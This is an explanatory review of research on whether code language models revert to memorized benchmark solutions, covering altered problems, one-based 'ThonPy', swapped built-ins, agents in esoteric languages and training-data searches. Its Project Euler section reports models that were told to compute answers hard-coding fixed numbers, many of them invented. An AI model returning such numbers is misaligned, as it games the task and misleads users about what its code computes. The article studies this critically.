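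At 14 billion parameters, the Coder model has the higher index of the two, 0.031 against 0.011 on MBPP+ and 0.124 against 0.084 on BigCodeBench. But it also solved a larger share of the altered BigCodeBench problems in all five groups. As with the two versions of DeepSeek Coder on EvoEval, the model that looks worse on a relative measure would still have been the better choice for an altered task.

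### Does the index detect reversion?

A correct program for a lightly altered task also resembles the original solution, as the lowercase vowel counter does. A model that solved every altered problem could therefore have a high similarity, and its index would be zero only because its accuracy did not drop.

The similarities are low and vary little. Dividing the published indices by the accuracy drops gives similarities of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for the Qwen-2.5 Instruct models, and Llama's was 0.19. The accuracy drops vary much more, from zero to about 0.66. Because HMI is the product of the two, it is roughly proportional to the accuracy drop in these comparisons, and ranking the models by the drop alone would give nearly the same order.

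A similarity of 0.2 also has no clear meaning without something to compare it with. Two correct programs can look very different, and two unrelated Python functions will share some structure. The first version of the paper included a useful comparison. It measured each program's similarity to the original solution and to the *new* reference solution, and counted only the amount by which similarity to the original was greater. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on altered MBPP+ tasks, the average similarity was 0.157 to the original solution and 0.230 to the new one. Llama 3.1 8B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen2.5-7B also wrote code that was closer, on average, to the new solution. Widespread reversion should make code closer to the original on average, and none of the four models showed this pattern before further training.

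Those averages include correct programs, which resemble the new solution, so the failed programs could still resemble the old one more closely. A fair test would compare only the failed programs with both reference solutions. HMI has no second comparison, which makes it harder to interpret than the score it replaced.

A program can resemble the original solution and still use the new information, as a case study from the first version shows. The original task is to find the area of a rectangle from its two sides. The altered task gives the perimeter and one side. With a perimeter of 14 and a side of 3, the other side is 4 and the area is 12. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B subtracted twice the known side from the perimeter but forgot to halve the result, so its program returns 8 × 3 = 24. This is an ordinary geometry mistake in a program that clearly uses the new information, though Zhang and colleagues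 call it memorization. The original solution would multiply the two inputs and return 14 × 3 = 42.

Versions of the model that the researchers had trained further did multiply the perimeter by the side. The paper calls this calculation meaningless, but it is what the original solution does when given the new inputs. All of these programs end by multiplying two numbers, but running them on one rectangle is enough to distinguish a return to the original solution from a mistake in solving the altered problem.

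In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) had four open models complete functions from the models' own training data. A coding agent then ran each completion and the original function on about ten inputs, and the researchers treated the two as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched. Of the completions that closely resembled the original text, 66.9% were not equivalent in behaviour. Conversely, a check of the text missed more than 90% of the functions that the behavioural test had flagged.

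Meeus and colleagues studied functions that were longer and messier than benchmark exercises, and they used a stricter threshold for resemblance than any in HMI, so their percentages don't carry over directly. They also tried structural measures, including comparisons of syntax trees, and found that asking a language model to judge equivalence came closer to the results of running the code. Even that method found only 68% of the equivalent functions when they set it to wrongly flag 1% of the non-equivalent ones.

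Zhang and colleagues make no claim about training data, and they accept that they can't guarantee equal difficulty for every pair of tasks. They also state that the rewording control leaves other explanations open, including that models generally fail to adapt to changed requirements and that the altered tasks are less like the tasks the models trained on. The first is a serious concession, because a model that is generally bad at following changed requirements would show a large drop in accuracy, and so a high index, without ever returning to an old solution.

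The models are also old. The Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3.1 families date from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues tested no model from 2026. The largest Qwen model's result on MBPP+ suggests that the leading models of October 2026 would show little or no net fall in accuracy on such short exercises. Results on BigCodeBench are harder to predict, because the largest model tested there still lost more than a third of its accuracy.

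### Counting reused algorithms

Song and colleagues come closer to counting reversions, and they tested newer models. Their 598 accepted problems are adapted from contest problems on sites such as Codeforces, and each requires a different algorithm or running time from its source. A typical change adds updates to a problem whose data was fixed, so precomputed sums no longer work. Besides accuracy, they report a "trap rate", the share of incorrect programs that reuse the source problem's algorithm. A checking program tests whether the old algorithm's structure is present and the new algorithm's is absent, and it also runs tests designed to defeat the old approach.

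In a sample of 400 failures by GPT-4o, 64.1% of the programs either reused the old solution or were too slow. Unrelated mistakes would produce a far smaller share. But a slow program is not necessarily the old solution, since someone who has never seen the original problem may also try the simplest method first and find that it takes too long.

The five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, solved on average 85.1% of the source problems and 53.6% of the altered ones. Song and colleagues also report a drop of 33.3% for the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, based on 52 problems per model. The altered problems can be much harder than their sources, so these drops are weaker evidence of reversion than a drop on a matched pair of tasks would be.

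Running time also complicates the definition. If the only change is that the input may contain 200,000 items instead of 2,000, the old program still gives the right answer to every input but takes too long. No discriminating input exists in the sense used so far, so the researcher has to treat the time limit as part of the required behaviour. This change is realistic because a programmer who says the data will be a hundred times larger is asking for a different program, even if every output stays the same.

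The trap rate can also miss reversions, because it counts only incorrect programs. One altered problem is a version of the knapsack problem in which choosing items by their value per unit of weight no longer gives the best result. In the runs that Song and colleagues sampled, the programs still chose items this way, but every program passed the functional tests, so the trap rate excluded them.

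## What happens when the rules of the programming language change?

Researchers can also change a rule of the programming language without changing the task. Python counts the items of a list from zero, so `lst[1]` is the second item. If researchers tell the model that counting now starts from one, `lst[1]` becomes the first item, and many published solutions to the same problems give wrong answers.

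A change like this mostly tests whether a model falls back on the pattern in its training data, where nearly every Python program counts from zero. But the new rule applies at every step of the program, so the model also has more chances to make a mistake than after a one-sentence change to the task.

### Python that counts from one

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that lists, tuples and strings count from one, as in MATLAB and R. The functions `range` and `enumerate` also start from one by default, while dictionaries and negative indices work as they do in Python. The instructions explain these rules and give ten lines of examples, such as `"abcde"[4] == "d"`. The ThonPy task is one of 11 that change a default condition but keep the general method of solution. Others include addition in unusual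 number bases and chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

One of the HumanEval problems they used asks for the sum of the even numbers at odd indices in a list. Written out as a loop, the Python solution comes to this:

```python
def add(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 == 0:
            total += lst[i]
    return total
```

The call to `range` produces 1, 3, 5 and so on in both languages, because the program specifies the starting point. In Python, these numbers select the second, fourth and sixth items. In ThonPy, they select the first, third and fifth:

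| List | Items selected in Python | Python result | Items selected in ThonPy | ThonPy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 88] | 88 | 88 | 4 | 4 |
| [4, 2, 6, 7] | 2, 7 | 2 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| [4, 5, 6, 7, 2, 122] | 5, 7, 122 | 122 | 4, 6, 2 | 12 |

To give the same results as in Python, the ThonPy program needs a different start and end for the range: `range(2, len(lst) + 1, 2)`. A model that changed only the start would have partially adapted the program. It would still return 2 for the second list, but it would return 0 for [4, 88] because the range stops before the last item.

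Wu and colleagues used ThonPy in two tasks. In the execution task, the model reads a finished program and predicts its output. In the generation task, it reads an ordinary HumanEval description and writes the function in ThonPy, which then has to pass the original tests. Many HumanEval solutions work in both languages because their results don't depend on how indexing works. The researchers therefore report separate scores for the 53 of 164 problems whose reference solution fails under ThonPy's rules.

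They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in their versions of March 2023, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest PaLM 2 model, with 50 programs per problem. The table gives pass@1 as a percentage. The scores for the other 111 problems are calculated here from the two sets that the researchers published:

| Model | 53 problems, Python | 53 problems, ThonPy | Other 111, Python | Other 111, ThonPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
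| GPT-4 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 90 | 81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9 | 25.1 | 76 | 50 |
| Claude 1.3 | 47.6 | 15.7 | 57 | 51 |
| PaLM 2 | 29.2 | 7.4 | 26 | 27 |

The 111 problems are a useful control because a model could ignore the new rule on most of them and still pass. GPT-4 lost 8 points on these problems and 42 points on the 53 problems where the rule matters, so the long, odd instructions can explain only a small part of its drop. Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 show the same pattern, which is roughly what we would expect from models that often kept writing Python.

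Much of GPT-3.5's trouble, however, can't be reversion, because it lost 26 points on problems where the ordinary Python reference solution still works. It may have overcorrected by shifting indices that it should have left alone, or the instructions may have confused it. Some of its own Python solutions may also use indices where the reference solution doesn't.

Some of the task descriptions also contradict their own examples. The description of `add` still refers to the numbers "at odd indices", and its example still gives 2 as the result for [4, 2, 6, 7]. In ThonPy, though, the odd indices hold 4 and 6, so a program that follows the description returns 10. The unchanged Python solution does this and fails the tests. Any of the 53 problems that mention an index by number could have the same fault, which would make the models look somewhat worse than they were.

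### What the comprehension check settles

A model that never took in the new rule would also score badly, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check to the execution task. After each of 150 programs, they asked for the output of five simple lines. One was `"qrstu"[4]`, which gives "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the main scores based on the 113 test cases for which the two languages give different outputs:

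| Model and instruction | Execution, Python | Execution, ThonPy | Check, Python | Check, ThonPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 58.4 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 73.5 | 24.8 | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 39.8 | 9.7 | 97.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 54.0 | 10.6 | 94.1 | 25.9 |
| Claude 1.3, direct answer | 35.4 | 13.3 | 96.5 | 31.1 |
| Claude 1.3, step by step | 36.3 | 6.2 | 85.1 | 37.3 |

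Working step by step, GPT-4 got 91% of the simple lines in the check right but only 25% of the full programs, so ignoring the rule doesn't explain its failures. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 got most of the simple lines wrong, so their low scores on the full programs don't show whether they could have used a rule they had understood.

However, a model can pass the check without much understanding. The instructions contain `"abcde"[4] == "d"`, and a model can answer a question about `"qrstu"[4]` by imitating that line. A failure is also ambiguous, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because even the simple lines require the model to work out what a program does. The instructions compare ThonPy to MATLAB and R, where a selection from 1 to 2 includes both items. A model that followed this comparison might answer "qr" for `"qrs"[:2]`, which is also the Python answer. The correct ThonPy answer is "q".

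The execution task was also the only one that included the check. Wu and colleagues assume that the check's results carry over to generation because the instructions were the same. That is reasonable, but a model could apply the rule when reading code and not when writing it.

### Extra work or old habits?

A more serious objection is that a changed rule makes every step harder. Someone who has counted from zero for years would also be slower and less accurate in ThonPy, even if they weren't reciting anything from memory.

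GPT-4's lower score in ThonPy is compatible with a model that understands the new rule and usually follows it. Working step by step, GPT-4 solved about a third as many programs in ThonPy as in Python (24.8 / 73.5 = 0.34). Suppose that it applied the rule correctly 91% of the time, in line with its check score, and that its mistakes were independent. The chance of making no mistake in eleven uses of the rule would then be 0.91¹¹, or about 0.35. With direct answers, where its check score was 78%, five uses would be enough to explain the drop. The `add` function has to look up three items even in a list of six, so longer programs could easily need that many uses.

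But the old rule still matters, because a model that slips has to produce some answer, and the obvious wrong answer for `"qrstu"[4]` is Python's. Habit explains which wrong answer the model gives, though extra work can explain how often it slips. The scores count only correct answers, so we can't tell from them how many of the wrong ones were exactly what Python would print. Wu and colleagues published the models' responses to this task, so anyone could check.

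Their arithmetic task better separates the effect of extra work from that of familiarity. GPT-4 added pairs of two-digit numbers in several bases, and the researchers chose only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. When answering directly, it got 82.3% right in base 8 but only 23.4% in base 9. Carrying works the same way in both, and base 9 is closer to ordinary arithmetic, but only base 8 is common in computing. GPT-4 also got 63.0% right in base 16, another common base in computing, compared with 38.4% in base 11. Extra work alone should not have given the common bases such an advantage.

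When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, seeing 16 solved addition problems raised its base-9 accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%. This suggests that most of its failures were not caused by a fixed limit on its ability to carry digits. It was still less accurate than in base 10, where it scored 99.9%.

### When `len` prints and `print` measures

Swapping two function names adds much less work than moving every index. In Python, `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it, but a single line can exchange them:

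```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The correct continuation is now `len(print(x))`, in which `print` returns the length of x and `len` displays it. The usual `print(len(x))` displays x and then crashes, because `len` now returns `None`, which has no length.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 such tests from functions in public GitHub repositories. In each test, they swapped two built-in functions that the code used. They then measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to the original GitHub continuation, which was now wrong, or to a version with the two names exchanged to match the swap.

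Every model gave a higher probability to the wrong version every time. In several families, the larger models also favored it more strongly. Researchers call this inverse scaling, because larger models usually do better. On this test, a higher loss means more confidence in the wrong version. The correlation between loss and model size, both on logarithmic scales, was 0.97 for the four original GPT-3 models (0.35 to 175 billion parameters) and 0.94 for both Meta's OPT family and OpenAI's InstructGPT.

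The smallest models already failed every test, so larger models could not fail more often, as the paper's title suggests they do. Only the models' confidence could get worse with size, and this pattern was weak or absent in models trained mainly on code. Salesforce's CodeGen models showed little change with size, and the larger of OpenAI's two Codex models had a lower loss than the smaller, though two models are too few to establish a trend. In the later Qwen-2.5 family, the relative drops in performance on altered MBPP+ problems shrank as the models grew.

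The comparison also favours the original code for a reason that has little to do with understanding. The original came from repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), so some of it may well have been in the models' training data, whereas nobody had written the exchanged version before the test. A larger model predicts human code better and memorises more of it, which would lead it to assign the original a higher probability even if the swap had some influence. To measure that influence, researchers would need to compare each model's preference between the two versions with and without the swap line.

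A model's preference between two prepared programs doesn't show what it would write. Miceli-Barone and colleagues couldn't see the probabilities that chat models assign to a given text, so they showed the models both programs and asked which was more likely to be correct. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time, and Anthropic's two models 10% to 18%, with the presumably larger one doing better. The researchers didn't mention the swap in the question, and a hurried human reader would probably also choose the program that looked normal.

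But a conversation with ChatGPT makes inattention a less convincing explanation. When asked about the first line, ChatGPT correctly explained that `len` would now print and `print` would now return a length. It still defended `print(len(x))`, even after the user questioned the answer and asked it to think step by step. Applying the rule only required exchanging two words, so extra work hardly explains the failure, though one conversation can't show how common it was.

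In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped functions that aren't built into Python and repeated the test on the original GPT-3 models. The models again preferred the wrong version, and the larger ones preferred it more strongly, but the preference was weaker overall than with built-in functions. This fits the idea that the preference gets stronger with exposure, since `len` and `print` appear in far more programs than any function from a single library.

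### Symbols with no old meaning

Another way to separate habit from extra work is to compare a familiar symbol that has a new meaning with a symbol that had no earlier meaning. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, created both kinds of symbol in a small version of C. They gave 11 models the formal rules of the language and asked what a program would do. One set of rules exchanges the meanings of common operators, so that 2 + 2 is 0 and "less than" means "greater than". Another replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script.

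If old habits are the main problem, the exchanged operators should cause more errors than the strange letters, which have almost no familiar meaning. The letters should cause at least as many errors if the main problem is having to look up rules. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because models split rare letters into more tokens. The median hand-written program grows from 81 to 142 tokens when the letters replace the operators. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) avoids most of this growth by choosing new symbols that each take a single token. It uses the same exchanged operators, but asks models whether a program will run or break a rule.

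Thimmaiah and colleagues report that the best accuracy was about 90% under the normal rules, and that scores fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed and the programs were more complex. They conclude that models often rely on what symbols usually mean. The drop alone doesn't establish this, because it combines the effects of the new meanings and the added complexity. The models also had trouble with long calculations in general. When they had to write out every step of a program's execution, most scored zero and the best scored 35%.

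### How agents with tools cope

The models in the ThonPy and name-swap tests couldn't run any code, whereas a coding agent can write a program, run it, read the error and try again. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents the same 80 short problems in each of four deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and its programs work by moving a pointer along a row of numbered cells and changing their contents. Befunge-98 programs can run in any direction across a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace programs use only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like scripts for a play.

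The problems themselves are ordinary, such as sorting a list or counting vowels, and earlier tests found that models solved nearly all of them in Python or JavaScript. The agents could run their programs as often as they liked. For each problem, they had three attempts at passing six hidden tests, and they learned only how many tests had passed. These are the percentages solved:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
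|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (very high reasoning effort) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

The six agents' scores are much closer together on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of repairs to real Python projects, ranging from 73% to 80%. The result for Kimi K2.5 may come from a different version of the model, because the paper's list of settings gives its technical name as `kimi-k2-thinking`.

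The two strongest agents usually wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing the code directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters by hand and failed the hidden tests. Without being told to, it then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500 characters of Brainfuck passed them all. In Python, the agent could name each cell and reuse arithmetic that already worked, instead of tracking the pointer's position through thousands of symbols.

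When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Generators in familiar languages other than Python helped too. Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems with JavaScript generators and 55 with Rust generators, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

So on the two hardest languages, the best agents mostly translated from a language they knew. But to write a working generator, an agent has to get the target language's rules right, once for each building block, and check them by running the result. The agents also solved about a third of the Brainfuck problems without a generator, so they could work directly in the language to some extent. Shakespeare is probably better evidence of that ability, because its programs are often simple enough to write by hand. Whitespace is weaker evidence, because ordinary editing tools tend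 to corrupt its invisible symbols, which makes a generator almost unavoidable.

Telling the weaker agents about the technique helped them little. With written advice based on the successful sessions, Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini improved only from 5 to 8. A small library of helper code, with no solutions in it, raised their totals to 64 and 53, but Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 with the same library. More chances to run code helped Opus 4.6 but hardly changed Haiku's results. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini had difficulty building reliable tools for the new language, which fits the extra-work explanation better than habit.

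These languages are a poor test of reversion, though. A Python program isn't valid Brainfuck, so an agent that falls back on Python can see the failure as soon as it runs the code. The four languages are also public, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim that they were absent from the agents' training data. ThonPy is far easier to learn but harder in one respect, because old Python code runs without an error and returns a plausible number. Sharma and colleagues didn't test a near-copy of a familiar language, and the agents they used are older than the leading models of October 2026. Even with a ThonPy interpreter, an agent would need a test that exposes the changed rule. For the `add` function, the input [4, 88] is enough, because the right answer is 88, while the old Python code returns 4 and the half-adapted version returns 0.

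## Does the behaviour show that the model saw the problem in training?

A model that keeps writing ordinary Python in ThonPy learned the habit from a huge number of programs, and nobody would conclude that it had seen one in particular. When a model returns the old solution to an altered HumanEval problem, researchers often do conclude that it had seen that problem. Their argument runs as follows:

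1. The model solves the original problem and fails the altered one.
2. The altered problem is as clear and as easy as the original, and its tests are correct, so the changed requirement caused the failure.
3. The failed program behaves like the original solution.
4. The model learned that program from a published copy of the problem.
5. The benchmark was therefore in the training data, and the model's score on it is too high.

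In EvoEval, Xia and colleagues inferred almost directly from lower scores that solutions had leaked into the training data. But harder tasks can also lower scores, and nobody had counted how often models returned the familiar solution.

A model may return the familiar solution to an altered problem because it tends to write programs like it, so the behaviour doesn't show that the model saw the original problem in training. Even if the problem was in the training data, the model's score isn't necessarily too high, because it might have solved the problem without having the solution in its training data.

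A good score on altered problems doesn't rule out contamination either. The model may have trained on the altered versions too, or it may have memorized the original solution and still be able to adapt it.

How much a single reversion reveals depends on how often the model would revert without having seen the problem. In terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{seen}\mid\text{reversion})}{P(\text{unseen}\mid\text{reversion})} = \frac{P(\text{seen})}{P(\text{unseen})}\times\frac{P(\text{reversion}\mid\text{seen})}{P(\text{reversion}\mid\text{unseen})}$$

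Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of a benchmark's problems were in the training data, and that the model reverts on 30% of the altered problems whose originals it saw and 20% of the others. One reversion raises the probability that the model saw the original from 20% to only 27%. If the model never reverted on problems whose originals it hadn't seen, one reversion would prove that it had seen the original. Nobody has measured either rate for a leading model, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of experiment.

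### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find out whether a model saw a problem is to look for the solution in its training data. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) did this for three families of open models in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*. StarCoderBase was trained on the Stack, a public collection of openly licensed code, and Pythia and CodeGen-NL were trained on the Pile, a general collection that includes code from GitHub.

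They compared each reference solution with every passage of the same length in the relevant files, counting how many characters would have to change to make the two identical. They then used Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in student programs, to compare the solution's syntax tree with those of the 500 closest passages. This second comparison catches copies with different variable names. Each problem got the higher of its two scores, and a score of 100 counted as "seen".

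| Benchmark | Solutions found in the Stack | Solutions found in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (500 test problems) | 104 (20.8%) | 18 (3.6%) |
| HumanEval (164 problems) | 31 (18.9%) | 20 (12.2%) |

The Stack's creators had already tried to remove both benchmarks by searching for matching text.

The largest StarCoderBase model, with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions were in the Stack and 33.8% of the rest. That gap alone is weak evidence that seeing the solutions helped, because short, easy functions are the most likely to appear in other people's code. But the Pile, which CodeGen-NL was trained on, contained only two of the 104 solutions, so CodeGen-NL can serve as a control. The largest CodeGen-NL model solved 11.5% of the 104 problems, compared with 19.6% of all 500. These problems were therefore, if anything, harder than average for a model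 that had seen almost none of their solutions.

This is good evidence that exposure to similar code raises scores. The same control doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile were also in the Stack. StarCoderBase and CodeGen-NL both did far better on the HumanEval problems they had seen, but those problems may have been easier.

It is less clear whether the models saw the benchmark itself. Riddell and colleagues searched for solutions, not task descriptions, so a matching function may come from a project unrelated to MBPP. One reference solution, for example, returns n − 1, which programmers often write.

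Dolos can also give a perfect score to a program that does the opposite of the reference solution. One MBPP task is to count the positive numbers in a list, and its reference solution counts every number that is zero or more. Dolos gave a score of 100 to a function from the Stack that counts every number that is zero or *less*, because the two syntax trees have the same shape. This is a serious fault for altered problems, because if someone changed the task from positive to negative numbers, this search couldn't distinguish a copy of the old solution from a copy of the new one.

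Having seen similar solutions in training didn't guarantee success either. One problem asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on, which is 12 for n = 6. The training data held at least ten programs similar to the solution, but StarCoderBase solved a much more common exercise, adding up all the whole numbers below n, and its function returns 15. The model seems to have fallen back on the familiar exercise even though it had seen code for the right one repeatedly, perhaps because the problem's description had never appeared beside that code.

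The search also misses some exposure because it covered only one solution per problem, and only the Python part of the Stack and the GitHub part of the Pile. The bigger limitation is that outsiders can't run such a search for the leading models of October 2026, because their developers generally don't publish the training data.

### Training a model on the original problems

Researchers can also deliberately train a model on the problems. In *Memorize or Generalize?*, the first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 226 MBPP+ problems and their solutions, and held out another 57. At intervals, they tested it on the training problems, reworded and altered versions of them, and the held-out problems. They also measured how similar its code for the altered problems was to the old and new reference solutions.

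| Passes over the 226 problems | Originals solved | Reworded solved | Altered solved | Held-out solved | Similarity to old solution | Similarity to new solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 62.8% | 44.2% | 56.1% | 0.157 | 0.230 |
| 10 | 65.4% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 56.1% | 0.295 | 0.217 |
| 20 | 82.3% | 81.4% | 42.9% | 47.4% | 0.499 | 0.234 |
| 60 | 94.2% | 92.5% | 42.9% | 45.6% | 0.612 | 0.279 |
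| 120 | 94.7% | 95.1% | 44.7% | 52.6% | 0.620 | 0.283 |

After 60 passes, the model solved 74 more of the original problems and only three fewer of the altered ones. The relative drop from the original to the altered problems nearly doubled, from 28% to 54%, almost entirely because the score on the originals rose. A larger drop can therefore indicate contamination even when the model is hardly any worse at following a changed requirement.

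But the model's code for the altered problems was on average closer to the new solutions before the training and much closer to the old ones afterwards. The averages include correct programs, but these can't account for the whole increase in similarity to the old solutions. Even if every correct program had been identical to the old solution, the failed ones would need an average similarity of at least 0.32 to bring the overall average to 0.612. So the model failed about as many altered problems as before, but with code that looked more like the old solutions.

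The results after ten passes are the best sign that exposure made adapting harder. The model then solved nine more originals and 17 fewer altered problems than before, while its score on the held-out problems was unchanged, so a general decline doesn't explain the loss. However, most of the loss had disappeared by the twentieth pass, and some of it may have been chance.

The same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is harder to interpret because the training seems to have damaged the model in general. Its score on altered problems fell from 42.0% to 19.0% after 20 passes, but its score on the held-out problems also fell, from 35.1% to 14.0%.

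These runs show that exposure can make a model's code for altered problems resemble the old solutions, but not that exposure is the usual cause. Sixty passes over a few hundred problems is far more concentrated exposure than a model gets when a benchmark is scattered through a huge collection of text.

Chen and colleagues also suspect some overlap between MBPP+ and the ordinary model's training data. The ordinary model solved 15 percentage points more of the original problems than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, but only 6 points more of the altered ones. This argument again relies on a score gap, without a search or a comparison of outputs. Extra training on code might well bring the largest gains on the most common kinds of exercise, whether or not the model had seen these particular problems. Zhang and colleagues later found that fine-tuning can raise their memorization index even on tasks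 outside the fine-tuning data, which is another reason not to treat a high index as proof of exposure.

### Comparing a model before and after it sees some code

The training run controlled the exposure but exaggerated it. Meeus and colleagues ran a more natural test on Olmo-3-32B, an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They took the versions from before and after midtraining, the stage that follows main training, and asked both to complete functions from the midtraining data. Each prompt gave the function's name, its inputs and the code before it, but no description of what the function should do.

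A function counted as functionally memorized if the later version of the model reproduced its behaviour in different-looking code and the earlier version didn't. Between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions met this definition, depending on the dataset and programming language. For the smaller Olmo-3-7B, the range was 0.7% to 2.8%. Near-verbatim copying that appeared only after the exposure was less common, at 1.0% or below.

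In one case, the function in the training data contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version of the model wrote a completely reorganised function that gave the same output on 80% of the test inputs, while the earlier version's output never matched. Nobody could work out those values from the function's name, so habit is a poor explanation for the match.

The earlier version is an important control because it already reproduced the behaviour of up to 6.3% of the functions in some sets. Without it, Meeus and colleagues would have attributed all of those matches to midtraining. The control is imperfect because some of the same code had also been in the main training data, and midtraining included much other material that could have made the model better at coding in general.

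The percentages probably don't apply to benchmark problems. The researchers chose functions of 10 to 50 lines with distinctive logic, whereas a typical HumanEval solution is shorter and has many more copies online.

Exact recall and habit look more like two ends of a scale than two separate mechanisms. A search for duplicates found that the Python functions whose behaviour Olmo-3-32B reproduced without copying the text had, on average, fewer than one near-copy in the midtraining data. But the data also contained about 83 functions that did something very similar to each of them but were written differently, compared with about 14 for ordinary functions. A model trained on 83 variations of one idea has learned a habit, but that habit comes from a specific and fairly small part of its training data.

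### Answers that are hard to reach by habit

The evidence that a model saw a problem in training is strongest when its output is very unlikely to have another source. Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, is useful because the answer to each problem is a single number. People have discussed the early problems online for years, while the later ones get far less attention.

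*An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (Adikari and Herath, 2026) tested Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 992 of the first 1,000 problems. The researchers told the models to write Java methods that calculate the answers, and not to insert answers they already knew. The models could not test their code. Many of the methods returned a fixed number anyway. The researchers could compare 1,843 of these numbers with a published answer, and 92 matched.

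All but one of the 92 matches came from problem 345 or earlier. For problems 1 to 100, 44.3% of the fixed numbers were right, compared with only 0.1% from problem 401 on. Adikari and Herath conclude that the models recalled the early answers and invented the later ones.

That is very plausible, but the early problems are also easier. The first is to find the sum of all multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000, which is 233,168. A model could work that out with a short formula before it writes any code, so a correct answer doesn't have to come from memory.

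Altering the problem would help to distinguish recall from calculation. In Project Euler's first problem, the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000 is 233,168. If the limit becomes 2,000, the answer is 931,668. A model that still returns just the number 233,168 has either recalled it or missed the new limit and done the old calculation. For a later problem whose answer takes millions of steps to calculate, recall would be the only reasonable explanation.

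The matches also varied widely between setups. With one of the two prompts, 15 of GPT-5.4 mini's 16 fixed numbers were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5, used through the coding tool Cursor, produced 387 fixed numbers across both prompts, and none was correct. Each setup ran only once, so these differences may not be stable. The low-cost models in the experiment also may not behave like the leading ones.

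In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairs to real Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, partly because frontier models had seen some of its problems in training. Meeus and colleagues report that OpenAI found these models reproduced the reference repairs word for word, or nearly so.

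A repair to a large project usually involves many small choices, such as what to call a new variable and where to put a check. Two programmers will rarely make all the same choices, so a word-for-word match with the reference solution is much better evidence of exposure than a program that merely behaves like it. A match is much weaker evidence when the repair is a single obvious line.

OpenAI also found that the tests reject correct solutions for at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. It had picked problems that models often failed, so that share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Bad tests make contamination matter more. If a test accepts only one of several correct repairs, a model that has memorized the published repair will pass, while one that works out a different correct repair will fail. The difference in their scores would be a poor measure of which model is better at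 repairing code. The audit covered models available by early 2026, so it doesn't include the leading models of October 2026.

### Results that seem to point the other way

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) found less evidence of memorization than many researchers expected. They tested eight open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder, Code Llama and StarCoder, on 19 benchmarks. Researchers have long suspected that one of these benchmarks, Defects4J, a well-known set of 854 bugs from real Java projects, is in training data.

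They changed the input in five increasing steps and recorded the sharpest fall in performance from one step to the next, which they call sensitivity. They reworded the text in tasks that start from a description and gave the variables random names in tasks that start from code. They expected performance to fall suddenly if the model had memorized an answer and gradually if it had learned the general method.

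Sensitivity on Defects4J was between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other sets of bugs. On CVEFixes, a collection of security repairs, it was below 0.1 for every model. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may have generalised from these benchmarks rather than merely memorised them.

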